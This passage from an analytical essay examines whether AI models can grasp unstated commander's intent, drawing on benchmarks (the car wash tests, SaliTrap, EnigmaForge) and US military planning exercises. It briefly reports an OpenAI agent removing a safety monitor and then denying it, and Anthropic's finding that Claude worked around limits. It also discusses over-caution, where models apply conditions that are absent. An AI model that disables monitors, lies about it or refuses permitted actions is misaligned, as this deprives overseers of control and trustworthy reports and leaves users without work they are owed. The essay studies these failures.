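If A scores two points higher than B, the formula gives an 88 percent chance that a judge will prefer A. The developers then adjust the language model to produce responses with higher scores.

These comparisons teach a model what people take an instruction to mean. Most judges would prefer a plan that leaves the bridge standing to one that shells the roadway. They can choose without stating a rule, as Polanyi's police witnesses could, and their tacit knowledge affects the model through their choices.

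The choice of judges also matters, because people who mostly compare answers to everyday requests can pass on little about how officers weigh risk. Judges can reward only what they notice, so a well-written plan with a hidden flaw may score highly. The resulting score probably still has gaps that nobody has listed, and a program that maximises it hard enough could run into the problem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell described.

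Some developers also publish principles for their models. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI called faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach" (quoted in Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use "good judgment in situations their instructions don’t explicitly address". Officers under mission command similarly need to understand their commander's intent to use good judgment in situations their orders don't cover.

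The Spec also limits that judgment. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not fully anticipate. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI wants the model to point out consequences the person may have overlooked, without treating its prediction of their decision as the decision itself. At the bridge, a unit that learned of the cancelled crossing would tell headquarters that the attack might now be pointless and ask what to do. This works when a user can reply in seconds, but a unit whose radio is jammed has to act on its prediction of what headquarters would decide.

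Like any specification, the Spec needs interpretation. OpenAI wrote in an earlier explanation, *our approach to the model spec*, that the preamble, which sets out the document's aims, should help resolve ambiguities, much as a purpose clause does in an order. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

The document is evidence of what OpenAI is aiming for. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admits its models do not yet fully reflect the document. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

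### Inferring the purpose of an order

A good reader of orders works backward from the words to the purpose behind them. Probability theory describes how an ideal reader would do this:

P(purpose | wording) ∝ P(purpose) × P(wording | purpose)

The first term on the right is the *prior*, which is how likely the purpose was before the order arrived. The second is the chance that a commander with that purpose would choose those words.

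Suppose interference cuts off the end of the order, and the unit receives only "secure the bridge by 0600". The commander may want to use the bridge or to deny it to the enemy. Let the chance of writing "secure" be 0.6 for a commander who wants to use it, and 0.2 for one who wants to deny it, who might well have written "block" or "destroy" instead. If the unit learned from a war in which the army was advancing, its prior for use might be 0.8. Then

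P(use | "secure") = (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.48 / 0.52 ≈ 0.92

If it learned from a different war, in which the army was retreating and took bridges mainly to stop the enemy from crossing, its prior might be 0.2:

P(use | "secure") = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 0.43

In both cases, the word "secure" triples the odds that the commander wants to use the bridge. The second unit may have absorbed as much background as the first, but that background comes from the wrong war, so the unit still thinks the commander probably wants only to deny the bridge to the enemy. Knowing that models in general absorb context from data is therefore little help in judging a particular model until someone has examined where its data came from.

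More evidence can correct a bad prior. If the second unit also knows that the brigade has brought its tank-recovery vehicles forward, and this is four times as likely when a crossing is planned, the probability that the brigade will use the bridge rises from 0.43 to 0.75. The brigade could also give the unit the order from the headquarters above, which may show whether the army is advancing. The unit can also act sensibly while unsure. Demolishing the bridge would only keep the enemy from using it, while capturing it intact and holding it would also let the brigade use it.

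A language model may reach similar answers without carrying out this calculation, because training on text pushes it towards them when the orders in its data resemble the one it is given. But text is a biased sample of what armies do. Histories dwell on bridges that soldiers stormed or blew up, and rarely mention the many that a column drove across.

### Tacit knowledge in a network

Budding argues that at least some language models have tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Davies wanted a category between a rule that a program stores explicitly and behaviour that merely happens to fit a rule. A model that had only memorised many sentences about bridges might answer questions about them correctly without having tacit knowledge.

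Imagine a network that completes sentences about landmarks. It answers "Paris" to "The Eiffel Tower is in" and to "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to". It may have memorised each sentence separately, or one internal structure may produce both answers. Only in the second case would Davies credit it with tacit knowledge. He set three conditions:

- **Semantic description:** the network's inputs and outputs stand for something.
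- **Causal systematicity:** a common internal cause produces all the answers that depend on the same fact.
- **Syntactic structure:** inputs with the same meaning share a property that brings this common cause into play.

Davies thought neural networks could not meet the last condition, because their internal pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers. She argues that this similarity is enough to send the patterns through the same processing, even though they are not identical.

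A 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues suggests that a language model's related answers have a common cause. They edited a fact inside a model by changing some of its weights. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model also gave the new location when they reworded the question, and most unrelated answers stayed the same. When an edit moved the tower to Berlin, the model wrote that a person walking to it would pass the Brandenburg Gate. If the model had only memorised separate sentences, each edit should have changed only one of them.

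Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread, or changed unrelated answers. Another team found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well, so the method may not show where a model stores a fact. The experiment used GPT-J, an early model, though Budding thinks it reasonable to expect the same of later models.

If Budding is right, one fact about the weight of tanks could affect how a model interprets many differently worded orders. But Davies's tacit knowledge differs from the kind that worried Polanyi. Anyone can say where the Eiffel Tower is, and the fact is tacit in the network only because nobody can read it directly from the weights. Budding's argument does not show that a model has the officers' unwritten standard for how long to wait for a bus, which Collins would class as collective tacit knowledge. It also does not show whether a model will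 use a fact when it makes a plan, which only tests of the model's behaviour can establish.

### A claimed proof that learning cannot work

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that nobody can produce human-like thinking by learning from data in any feasible amount of time. This would put a limit on the whole reply. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Ingenia needs a reasonable chance of finding a program A, no larger than a given size, for which

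Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of things people might do in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and n measures how complex the situations are. Ingenia's program only has to beat the success rate of random guessing, which is the first term on the right, by a small margin, ε(n).

The proof works by contradiction. It uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which someone receives samples of data and must determine whether some small program predicts the data perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than guessing, given that one of these is true. Theorists had already shown that this problem is intractable, meaning that the resources needed to solve it grow astronomically with its size. Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for Ingenia's task would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so no such method can exist. They conclude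 that current AI systems are "decoys", which look human-like only because people have not tested them critically enough.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in this argument. The proof requires Ingenia's method to work on any data that a computer can efficiently generate, including data that has nothing to do with people. But human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players' moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method could exploit that structure and still fail on the artificial data in Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would imply that it is intractable to learn to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection, which neural networks learned to do in 2012, or even to tell dark pictures from light ones.

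This objection seems to defeat the proof. Guerzhoy says he has not proved the opposite, so whether networks can learn officers' judgment from data remains an empirical question. An army also needs much less than a human mind. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that building one capacity at a time would not help, because language and reasoning each cover an unlimited range of situations. But their theorem gives no figure for how often the unit would make mistakes in the situations it is likely to meet.

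The researchers also have an objection that does not depend on the proof. In an article from Radboud University, one of them compares AI models to tide tables, which let people predict the tides long before they understood what caused them. An army fording an estuary could use such a table, but it would be in trouble on a night when a storm raised the water far above the predicted level. A model that has learned what usually happens at bridges, but not why, could fail in the same way.

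### What military records leave out

Guerzhoy notes that nobody could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret key if the data leave out the key. Some military context is likewise missing from the data, so better learning methods will not recover it.

Much of what the bridge order leaves unsaid has been published, including the weights of tanks, the loads that bridges can carry and the law of war. Commercial developers have much less access to classified material, such as an army's current plans, the real breakdown rate of its vehicles or the detailed rules of engagement for an operation. An army could train a model on its own classified records, but these usually contain the final order and leave out the options the staff rejected and the answer the commander gave when a captain asked what mattered most.

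Examples of what commanders want to avoid are especially hard to find. Klein found that intent statements seldom mention it, so even thousands of orders would give a model few examples to learn from.

Military records also contain little about restraint. A unit that holds its fire for ten minutes, lets a bus pass and crosses a little late may write nothing about it. If it fires and kills the passengers, there will be an investigation and perhaps a trial. A model trained on these records would have many examples of soldiers firing too soon and few of soldiers waiting the right amount of time. Officers also have good reason not to record the times they rightly departed from an order.

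Records are thin on the enemy's side as well, particularly for armies that keep their archives closed or write in languages with little text online. Records also always lag behind a war in progress, so a unit could not learn from them that the enemy began hiding explosives in buses last week.

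## Tests of whether models apply unstated conditions

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The person who posted it had asked four AI chat assistants, and all four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

This is a small frame problem. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, points out that the question omits the car's location, though people immediately assume it is at home. Walking moves the person but not the car, which a program with successor state axioms could prove in one step. The hard part is noticing that the car's position matters when the wording draws attention to the distance. The bridge order similarly draws attention to its deadline and not to the weight of tanks.

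Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the car wash question to 53 models for the AI company Opper. Eleven chose driving on the first try. When he asked each model ten more times, only five chose driving every time, and 33 never did. Two of the models that were right on the first try, both from Perplexity, gave the bizarre reason that producing the food to fuel the walk would pollute more than the drive.

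Another company, Rapidata, asked 10,000 people the same question, and 71.5 percent correctly chose driving. The survey was informal, and people choosing between two buttons had little reason to think hard, so many of the errors were probably careless. But tired officers also make careless errors, so a machine that sometimes makes this kind of mistake is not necessarily worse than the person it would replace.

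### How much the missing car counts

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly the need for the car affects a model's answer. They used seven models with public weights, which let them calculate the exact probability of each answer, and gave each question a score:

s = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

The test varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for a car wash and for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A positive score means that the model prefers walking.

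A model that had fully grasped the condition would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance, so its score would always be negative and distance would make no difference. None of the seven behaved like this. As the distance grew, each model's score for the car wash fell in much the same way as its score for the coffee shop, but from a lower starting point:

s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ

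Here d is the distance and δ is a roughly constant shift, which ranged from −2.0 to −10.1 depending on the model. These are the results for three of the models:

| Model | Score at 10 m, coffee shop | Score at 10 m, car wash | Prefers driving to coffee shop from | Prefers driving to car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
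| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B still recommended walking to a car wash one kilometre away. GPT-OSS-120B correctly chose driving at every distance, but its score also fell as the distance grew. It favoured walking so weakly, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, that a small shift made it choose driving.

In these models, a short distance can outweigh the need for the car, even though the car is needed at any distance. A unit that weighed an intact bridge against its deadline in this way might spare the bridge when it had plenty of time and shell it when time was short, although the brigade needs the bridge in both cases.

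The method probably understates what the models can do, because it measures the answer before the model has written out any reasoning. The seven models are also small by current standards.

### Pairs of questions that differ in one fact

A model can answer the car wash question correctly by always recommending driving. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote questions in two versions. An unstated condition applies in one version, and a small edit removes it in the other. For example, someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card can leave the car at home. The researchers then calculated each model's *selectivity*, which is how much more often it takes the action a condition calls for when the condition holds than when it does not:

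S = P(C | condition holds) − P(C | condition removed)

C is the action the condition calls for, such as driving. A model that always adjusts correctly has a selectivity of 1. A model that always recommends driving has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0, although it would get full marks on a test that asked only about washing cars.

The main test has 100 pairs, which the researchers chose from 141 candidates. Five trained raters judged each version, and a pair survived only if at least four of them agreed on the right action in both versions. Two auditors also had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. In one pair, the only change is from a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. Ten models answered every question seven times. The table gives the results for the human raters and four of the models:

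| | Chose C when the condition held | Chose C when it did not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly more selective than the human raters, but the difference is too small to be meaningful. The other nine models were less selective than the raters. However, the human figure is inflated because the researchers kept only pairs on which these same raters agreed.

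All ten models applied a condition that was absent more often than they missed one that was present. Tests that include only questions where the condition holds cannot detect this error, so they flatter models that favour the cautious action. The inflation is easy to calculate. Compared with a model's average accuracy over both versions, its accuracy on the one-sided test is too high by

½ × (rate of applying absent conditions − rate of missing present ones)

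GPT-5.4 scores 92 percent on the one-sided test but 80.5 percent over both versions, a difference of 11.5 percentage points, or half of 31 − 8. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition, so it would rank first on a one-sided test. But in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually took the same action after the condition was removed, and it ranks fourth on selectivity.

Excess caution is a serious fault in a military unit. A machine that held its fire whenever a report mentioned civilians would do well in exercises that always had civilians on the bridge. In a real operation, it might keep holding its fire after a later report that they had all crossed.

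The models fairly often missed one type of condition, the car wash type, where some object has to be at the destination. Together, the ten models chose the right action 73 percent of the time when such a condition held, compared with at least 92 percent for every other type. GPT-5.4 was right 47 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. A military equivalent would be a plan that sends engineers to a damaged bridge by the fastest route but leaves their bridging equipment behind.

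Graders of such tests can also make mistakes. In one check, Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 the hidden condition and had it grade answers. In cases where the condition no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. An umpire at an exercise who has a list of things the unit should notice could easily make the same mistake.

### Making a model state its goal

Better instructions might get a model to use knowledge it already has. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of several sets of instructions. With no instructions, it was wrong every time. When Jo supplied facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, it was right 6 times. When Jo instead made it describe the situation and the task before recommending an action, it was right 17 times. The task it described was mainly about the car in all 17 right answers and about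 the person in the 3 wrong ones.

This suggests that having a machine restate an order's purpose, as in a back brief, may help more than adding facts. But Jo tested only the version of the question in which driving is right. Li and colleagues tried three similar prompts with four models, using both versions of their pairs. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. When they told GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering, it applied absent conditions more often. A fourth prompt, which asked models to imagine that the main resource in the question was unavailable, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53.

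How well Jo's method works also depends on what else the instructions contain. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) used it with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got 100 correct answers out of 100. But when the method was part of more than 60 lines of instructions for an interview-coaching product, the model was right 0 to 30 percent of the time. Those instructions encouraged the model to put its conclusion first, and in one reply it recommended walking before correctly working out that the car had to be there.

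A model writes its answer in order, so it cannot improve a conclusion with reasoning that comes afterward. Jo had switched off the mode in which the model reasons before answering, and leaving it on might have prevented the mistake. Armies often want reports that open with the conclusion, so a model probably needs to reason before it writes such a report.

### Tasks that cannot be done

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested models on SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 tasks that are impossible for a reason the user does not mention. In one, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, and the user asks how many trips this will take and what it will cost. The question includes the distance, the worker's walking speed and the price of each trip, but the model has to notice that the sand will run out of the funnel.

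A model avoids the trap if it identifies the problem and does not go on to produce a plan. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 54.8 percent of the traps, and eight of the 12 avoided fewer than 30 percent. Models did worse on questions that contained more numbers. This could matter for military orders, which are full of times, distances and quantities.

Wu and colleagues selected questions that models had failed, using four strong models that were also among the 12 in the final test. As they acknowledge, the results don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. The test also included no versions in which the task was possible, so a model that objected to every request would have got a perfect score. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on Li and colleagues' pairs, avoided only 14.4 percent of the traps in this test. Choosing between two actions is apparently quite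 different from telling a user who wants a calculation that the task makes no sense.

Wu and colleagues then left out the story and the numbers and asked four of the models directly whether the impossible step was possible. The models answered correctly more than 90 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had the knowledge but the task's presentation suppressed it. However, they repeated only the questions on which a model had noticed the problem and carried on regardless, so it is not surprising that the model had the knowledge. Ten of the 12 models more often produced the whole plan without any objection.

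In another experiment, which is better evidence about those cases, they told DeepSeek V4 Pro to check first whether a task was physically possible. The share of answers that raised no objection fell from 43 to 5 percent, so the model usually had the knowledge. But it avoided only 42.5 percent of the traps, mostly because it recognised the problem too late or supplied a plan anyway.

### Knowing, applying and acting

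A model that recommends shelling the bridge could be failing in any of three ways. It may lack the information that shellfire can make a bridge too weak for tanks. It may have this information, and give it when asked, but not use it when drawing up the plan. Or it may note in the plan that the shelling will ruin the crossing and recommend it anyway. More training data could supply the missing information, and a reminder might get a model to use the information it has, but neither would necessarily help if the model had already identified the problem and not acted on it.

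*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction for models that have to work out what other people believe. A model may lack the ability, may have it but not use it unprompted, or may represent the belief internally without connecting it to its choice of action. A quiz tests only whether the model has the ability. A better test would change the model's internal representation of a belief during a game and check whether its moves changed. One suitable game is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players must consider what others know.

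*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study of research judgment, suggests that models do lack some knowledge. It had models choose between proposals for AI safety research in 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' choices 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for people. Guessing would match 50 percent, and with only 92 pairs, the best model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Wang (2026) reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance and one below it.

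Experts' sense of which research is promising resembles what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, and newer models do not seem to have learned more of it. The officers' standard for how long to wait for a bus may be just as hard to learn from text. But people matched the experts only about three-quarters of the time, so some of what the models failed to predict may have been personal taste.

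Most wrong answers to the car wash question are probably failures to apply knowledge, since it is widely known that a car wash needs a car. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) looked for direct evidence inside two open models. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal numbers whether a question's unstated condition applied. The classifier was right 94.5 percent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88 percent for GPT-OSS-20B.

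They then gave each model a question that stated the condition, and copied part of its internal state into a run on the version that left the condition out. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting wrong one by about 600. In GPT-OSS-20B it had almost no effect, which suggests that a model can represent a condition without using it to choose an answer. The evidence is not conclusive, because the classifier may have detected a regular difference in wording between the two kinds of question instead of the condition itself.

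Models can also misapply rules they have been given. In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) tested three models from 2024 on puzzles about stacking blocks and moving crates. Some answers changed objects that an action had not touched, which Wu and Liu link to the frame problem. Others missed side effects, such as a block being uncovered when the one above it is lifted, or added preconditions that the rules did not contain. Wu and Liu do not report how common each error was. The comparison with classical AI is loose, because a logic program fails when it lacks a statement it needs, whereas these models had the rules and did not follow them.

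Oka's test of the frame problem cannot detect a failure to apply knowledge, because Oka tells the model to sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones. The test also uses a single scenario, which each model tried five times. ChatGPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own.

SaliTrap has the clearest examples of models failing to act on information they have. In 44 percent of its questions, GLM-5.1 recognised the task was impossible and still did what the user asked. Some of Shattuck's company commanders likewise stuck to their assigned missions when events called for a different action. Models may also work around a limit instead of stopping, as Anthropic reported of Claude in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026).

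### Newer models

Most of these results are for models that their developers have since replaced. *EnigmaForge* (2026) tested newer models on stories that contain an unstated problem. To succeed, a model has to get every fact in the story right and take the action the problem requires. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 80.1 percent of the time and GPT-6 Sol 75 percent. Telling Astra what the question was made no difference.

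Claude Opus 5.5 did much worse, succeeding only 22 percent of the time when nobody told it the question, even though it had the second-best score for recovering the facts (0.919 out of 1). Some of those failures may have come from small factual errors, since a single one is enough to fail. But given its high score for facts, it probably often understood the story and did not act on the problem. Three other models succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. For most models, being told the question helped more as the stories became more complex.

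*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) found a smaller gap in 400 scenarios about human rights in everyday life. All 15 models scored higher for understanding a person's situation than for working out what that situation allowed the person to do. The second score was 24 percent lower on average, but only 5 percent lower for GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, since the judge could have graded one more harshly than the other.

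GPT-6 Astra's result is good evidence that some language models can act on a problem that no one has pointed out. Claude Opus 5.5's result means that an army could not assume another model can do this just because it recovers the facts equally well.

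## AI planners in military exercises

The tests described so far used short questions, and few of them concerned war. In 2025 the US armed forces tried AI on longer staff problems, in which a plan has to account for dozens of facts about weapons, fuel, time and terrain.

### Matching weapons to targets

The US Air Force ran three trials that year under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. For the second, in Las Vegas, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build software for a task called "match effectors", which means picking the best available weapon system to destroy a target that somebody has already identified. In the Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that machines answered in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working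 alone, with about the same accuracy. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

Major General Robert Claude was more guarded when he described the trial to reporters. By his figures, staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, but some of the software's plans would not have worked. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he called the errors subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. The headline of TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* suggests that the software made things up, but a plan that relies on a sensor that cannot see through cloud overlooks a real condition.

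The only kind of error General Claude described was a simple case of missed context. He said that developers have to make sure "all the right factors are included", and that two weeks had not been long enough. The Air Force had also not fully built weather into its simulations for the DASH series, so the software may have had no rule about weather, or no weather report to apply the rule to. Somebody could state either in a sentence, which makes it what Collins calls relational knowledge. Henley reports that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. The sceptics are right that a specification fails in situations it doesn't cover, but engineers can fill a gap quickly once they know about it. Until they fill it, people have to catch the errors, and at 70 percent a batch of 6,000 recommendations would contain 1,800 invalid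 ones.

The task also gave the software little chance to misread a commander's purpose, because somebody had already decided what to destroy. At the bridge, software like this would work out which weapon would best destroy the defenders' position, but somebody else would have to notice that the roadway must survive.

### What "viable" measured

DASH-3, in autumn 2025, came closer to testing commander's intent. Both the software and human operators from the United States, Canada and Britain drew up whole courses of action, which are sequences of moves that should align with the commander's intent. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that software could produce a plan in under a minute, and that the best system's plans showed "97% viability and tactical validity". People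 typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met the standard.

Henley does not explain how the plans were scored. The article mentions risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the choice of routes, so a viable plan was presumably one that made tactical sense and that the available forces could carry out. A commander might still not want such a plan, since shelling the defenders off the bridge could be viable, with guns in range and enough ammunition, and still ruin the crossing. Shattuck had commanders judge whether each response matched their intent, but the Air Force reported no such judgment for DASH-3.

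The comparison is between the best of several systems and people in general. Henley gives no figure for the other systems or for the best human team, which presumably did better than 48 percent. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, gave more caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress, gave them problems outside their normal training, and replaced the classified data they were used to with unclassified approximations. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

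Even so, the best system retained briefing material that people often forgot or misremembered under pressure. Both sides received about 20 pages of documents before the trial, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets of how well different missiles and jammers worked. As Ohlund put it, "The computer does not forget." This is good evidence that software can apply a large amount of explicit background faster and more consistently than tired staff can. But the company behind the best system had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written parts of the briefing for its algorithm, so people had already picked out some of what mattered.

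Organisers also supplied the trial's surprises, announcing bad weather by hand, for instance by closing an airfield or imposing a delay. Henley does not report how well the software's plans held up after such announcements, which would be better evidence of its grasp of intent than the 97 percent figure. One operator, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on.

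### Two exercises at the War College

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, are much less encouraging. They describe two exercises that the US Army War College ran in July 2025 with Donovan, a planning tool from Scale AI that used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

On 18 July a team of staff officers played a wargame set in the Pacific. Because of what happened in earlier games, the organisers had discouraged them from using the planning software Donovan at the start, but the team used it as soon as the rules allowed. Its first plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this half an hour into the game, and even then one of them deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

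Wilcox and Metcalf do not say whether Donovan had the resource figures. If it lacked them, the team could have supplied them. If it had them, it failed to apply what it knew, like Dennett's robot R1. Donovan also had a more ordinary weakness. Pfaff (2026) notes in *Fighting with Data*, a War College monograph, that it could not calculate, so it would guess if asked to allow for terrain or rates of movement.

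In the other exercise, on 1 July, Army strategists in training had to propose US policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. Afterwards the lead facilitator remarked that students had stopped addressing Taiwan in their proposals since it dropped out of the news. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and the model never raised it.

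The omission matters because a response to China that overlooks Taiwan could go badly wrong. But the students missed it too, which the facilitator attributes to their following the headlines. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models have done much better at finding problems nobody pointed out, as GPT-6 Astra's results on *EnigmaForge* show.

### What planners used the models for

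The Marine Corps' staff college gave a small number of students a language model for four planning exercises in 2024–25. Chapa and Cantu report in *Human-Machine Planning* (2025) that students used it mostly at the beginning, for mission analysis, when a team is still gathering ideas about the problem. They also used it more outside their own fields. An Army artillery officer was keen to consult it when his role was logistics or information planner. In the largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialities, and those who consulted the model often found its answers redundant.

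This pattern suggests that the model could supply what everyone in a field knows, which is much of what a mission order leaves out. It was less useful to people who already had that knowledge. A planner working outside his own field is also the least likely to spot a subtle error, which makes relying on the model risky. The college did not measure the quality of the plans. The evidence comes from surveys and records of how often students used the tool, and students often asked each other instead.

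The Modern War Institute gives a similar account of a staff that used an AI tool for mission analysis. The operations officer began with a working draft instead of a folder of notes, but people still had to validate the essential tasks and judge the assumptions and risks.

Automated planning is harder to introduce at lower levels of command. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted a commercial platform from Palantir to draw up courses of action for a battalion, as a proof of concept. They trained its model further on military manuals and tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. The model produced effective plans for some scenarios, but it also misinterpreted data, gave inconsistent answers and handled graphics poorly. Its trouble with graphics matters because an order usually comes with a map,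 whose symbols show boundaries and objectives that the text may not repeat. A model that cannot read these symbols misses part of the commander's explicit intent, even before it has to infer what the commander left out.

Dividing the work among several AI agents can also lose information. In a trial on another Palantir platform, described in Small Wars Journal, one agent wrote the briefing slides from the other agents' products without access to the original scenario. If an earlier agent had dropped a detail, such as a friendly patrol's return at 0545, the slide-writing agent could not have recovered it.

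### Inference without precedent

Wilcox and Metcalf think the missing Taiwan shows a limit that better models will not overcome. They argue that command requires *abduction*, inference from a puzzling fact to an explanation for it. In Pfaff's example, enemy vehicles are unusually far apart. Vehicles are harder to detect when they spread out, so perhaps these are trying to avoid detection. *Induction*, by contrast, extends a pattern. For example, enemy vehicles in a V formation have always been about to attack, so the ones in a V formation today are too.

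Wilcox and Metcalf argue that learned models will fail in the unprecedented situations that war keeps producing. They cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who studied command decisions from the Korean War onward and found no meaningful pattern in them. In their argument, a commander in such a situation has no past cases to extend and must find a new explanation, but learned models only extend patterns in their training data. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* had made the same case in 2025. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, add that extending patterns and finding new explanations are different forms of logic and neither can stand in for the other, so more data and computing power will not help.

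The argument is appealing partly because it uses "abduction" in two senses. In Pfaff's example the explanation is old, since soldiers have always spread out to hide. A language model could offer it because the idea appears many times in its training data. To rule out machines, the argument needs the stronger sense, in which the explanation is new. Taiwan is a poor example of that, because people have written about China's designs on the island for decades, and a model trained on their work has many precedents. The model and the students failed to recognise that a familiar fact was relevant, which is the relevance problem again.

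The claim that learned models can only extend patterns is also doubtful. It fairly describes how developers train them, but a system can acquire abilities that do not resemble its training. Pfaff mentions AlphaGo, a program that found strategies in the board game Go that it had not encountered in human play. Hunter and Bowen were writing about "narrow AI" and submitted their article in November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, but their claim also covers today's models because they say that more computing power cannot help.

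### What the new mathematics shows

In 2026 AI solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. One was the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. It limits how many pairs among a large number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Disproving it required arrangements with more such pairs than Erdős thought possible, and no earlier work contained them. This suggests that learned models can do more than repeat what people have already done.

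A newsletter essay, *LLMs for theory-building*, suggests how induction can do the work of abduction. A machine can make a thousand guesses cheaply, and a checker keeps any that are right. If each guess independently has a probability p of being right, the chance of at least one success in N guesses is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each guess has a 0.001 chance of being right, a single guess almost always fails, but a thousand guesses include at least one right answer 63 percent of the time, and five thousand do so 99 percent of the time. Finding that answer depends on a checker that can recognize it. In mathematics the goal is explicit, and a computer can often verify a proof line by line.

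Nobody has a checker like that for a commander's unstated wishes. Suppose that one plan in ten does what the commander wants, that all of those are viable, and that half of the remaining plans are viable too. A test of viability then passes 55 plans in every hundred, and only ten of them are ones the commander wants:

10 / (10 + 45) ≈ 18 percent

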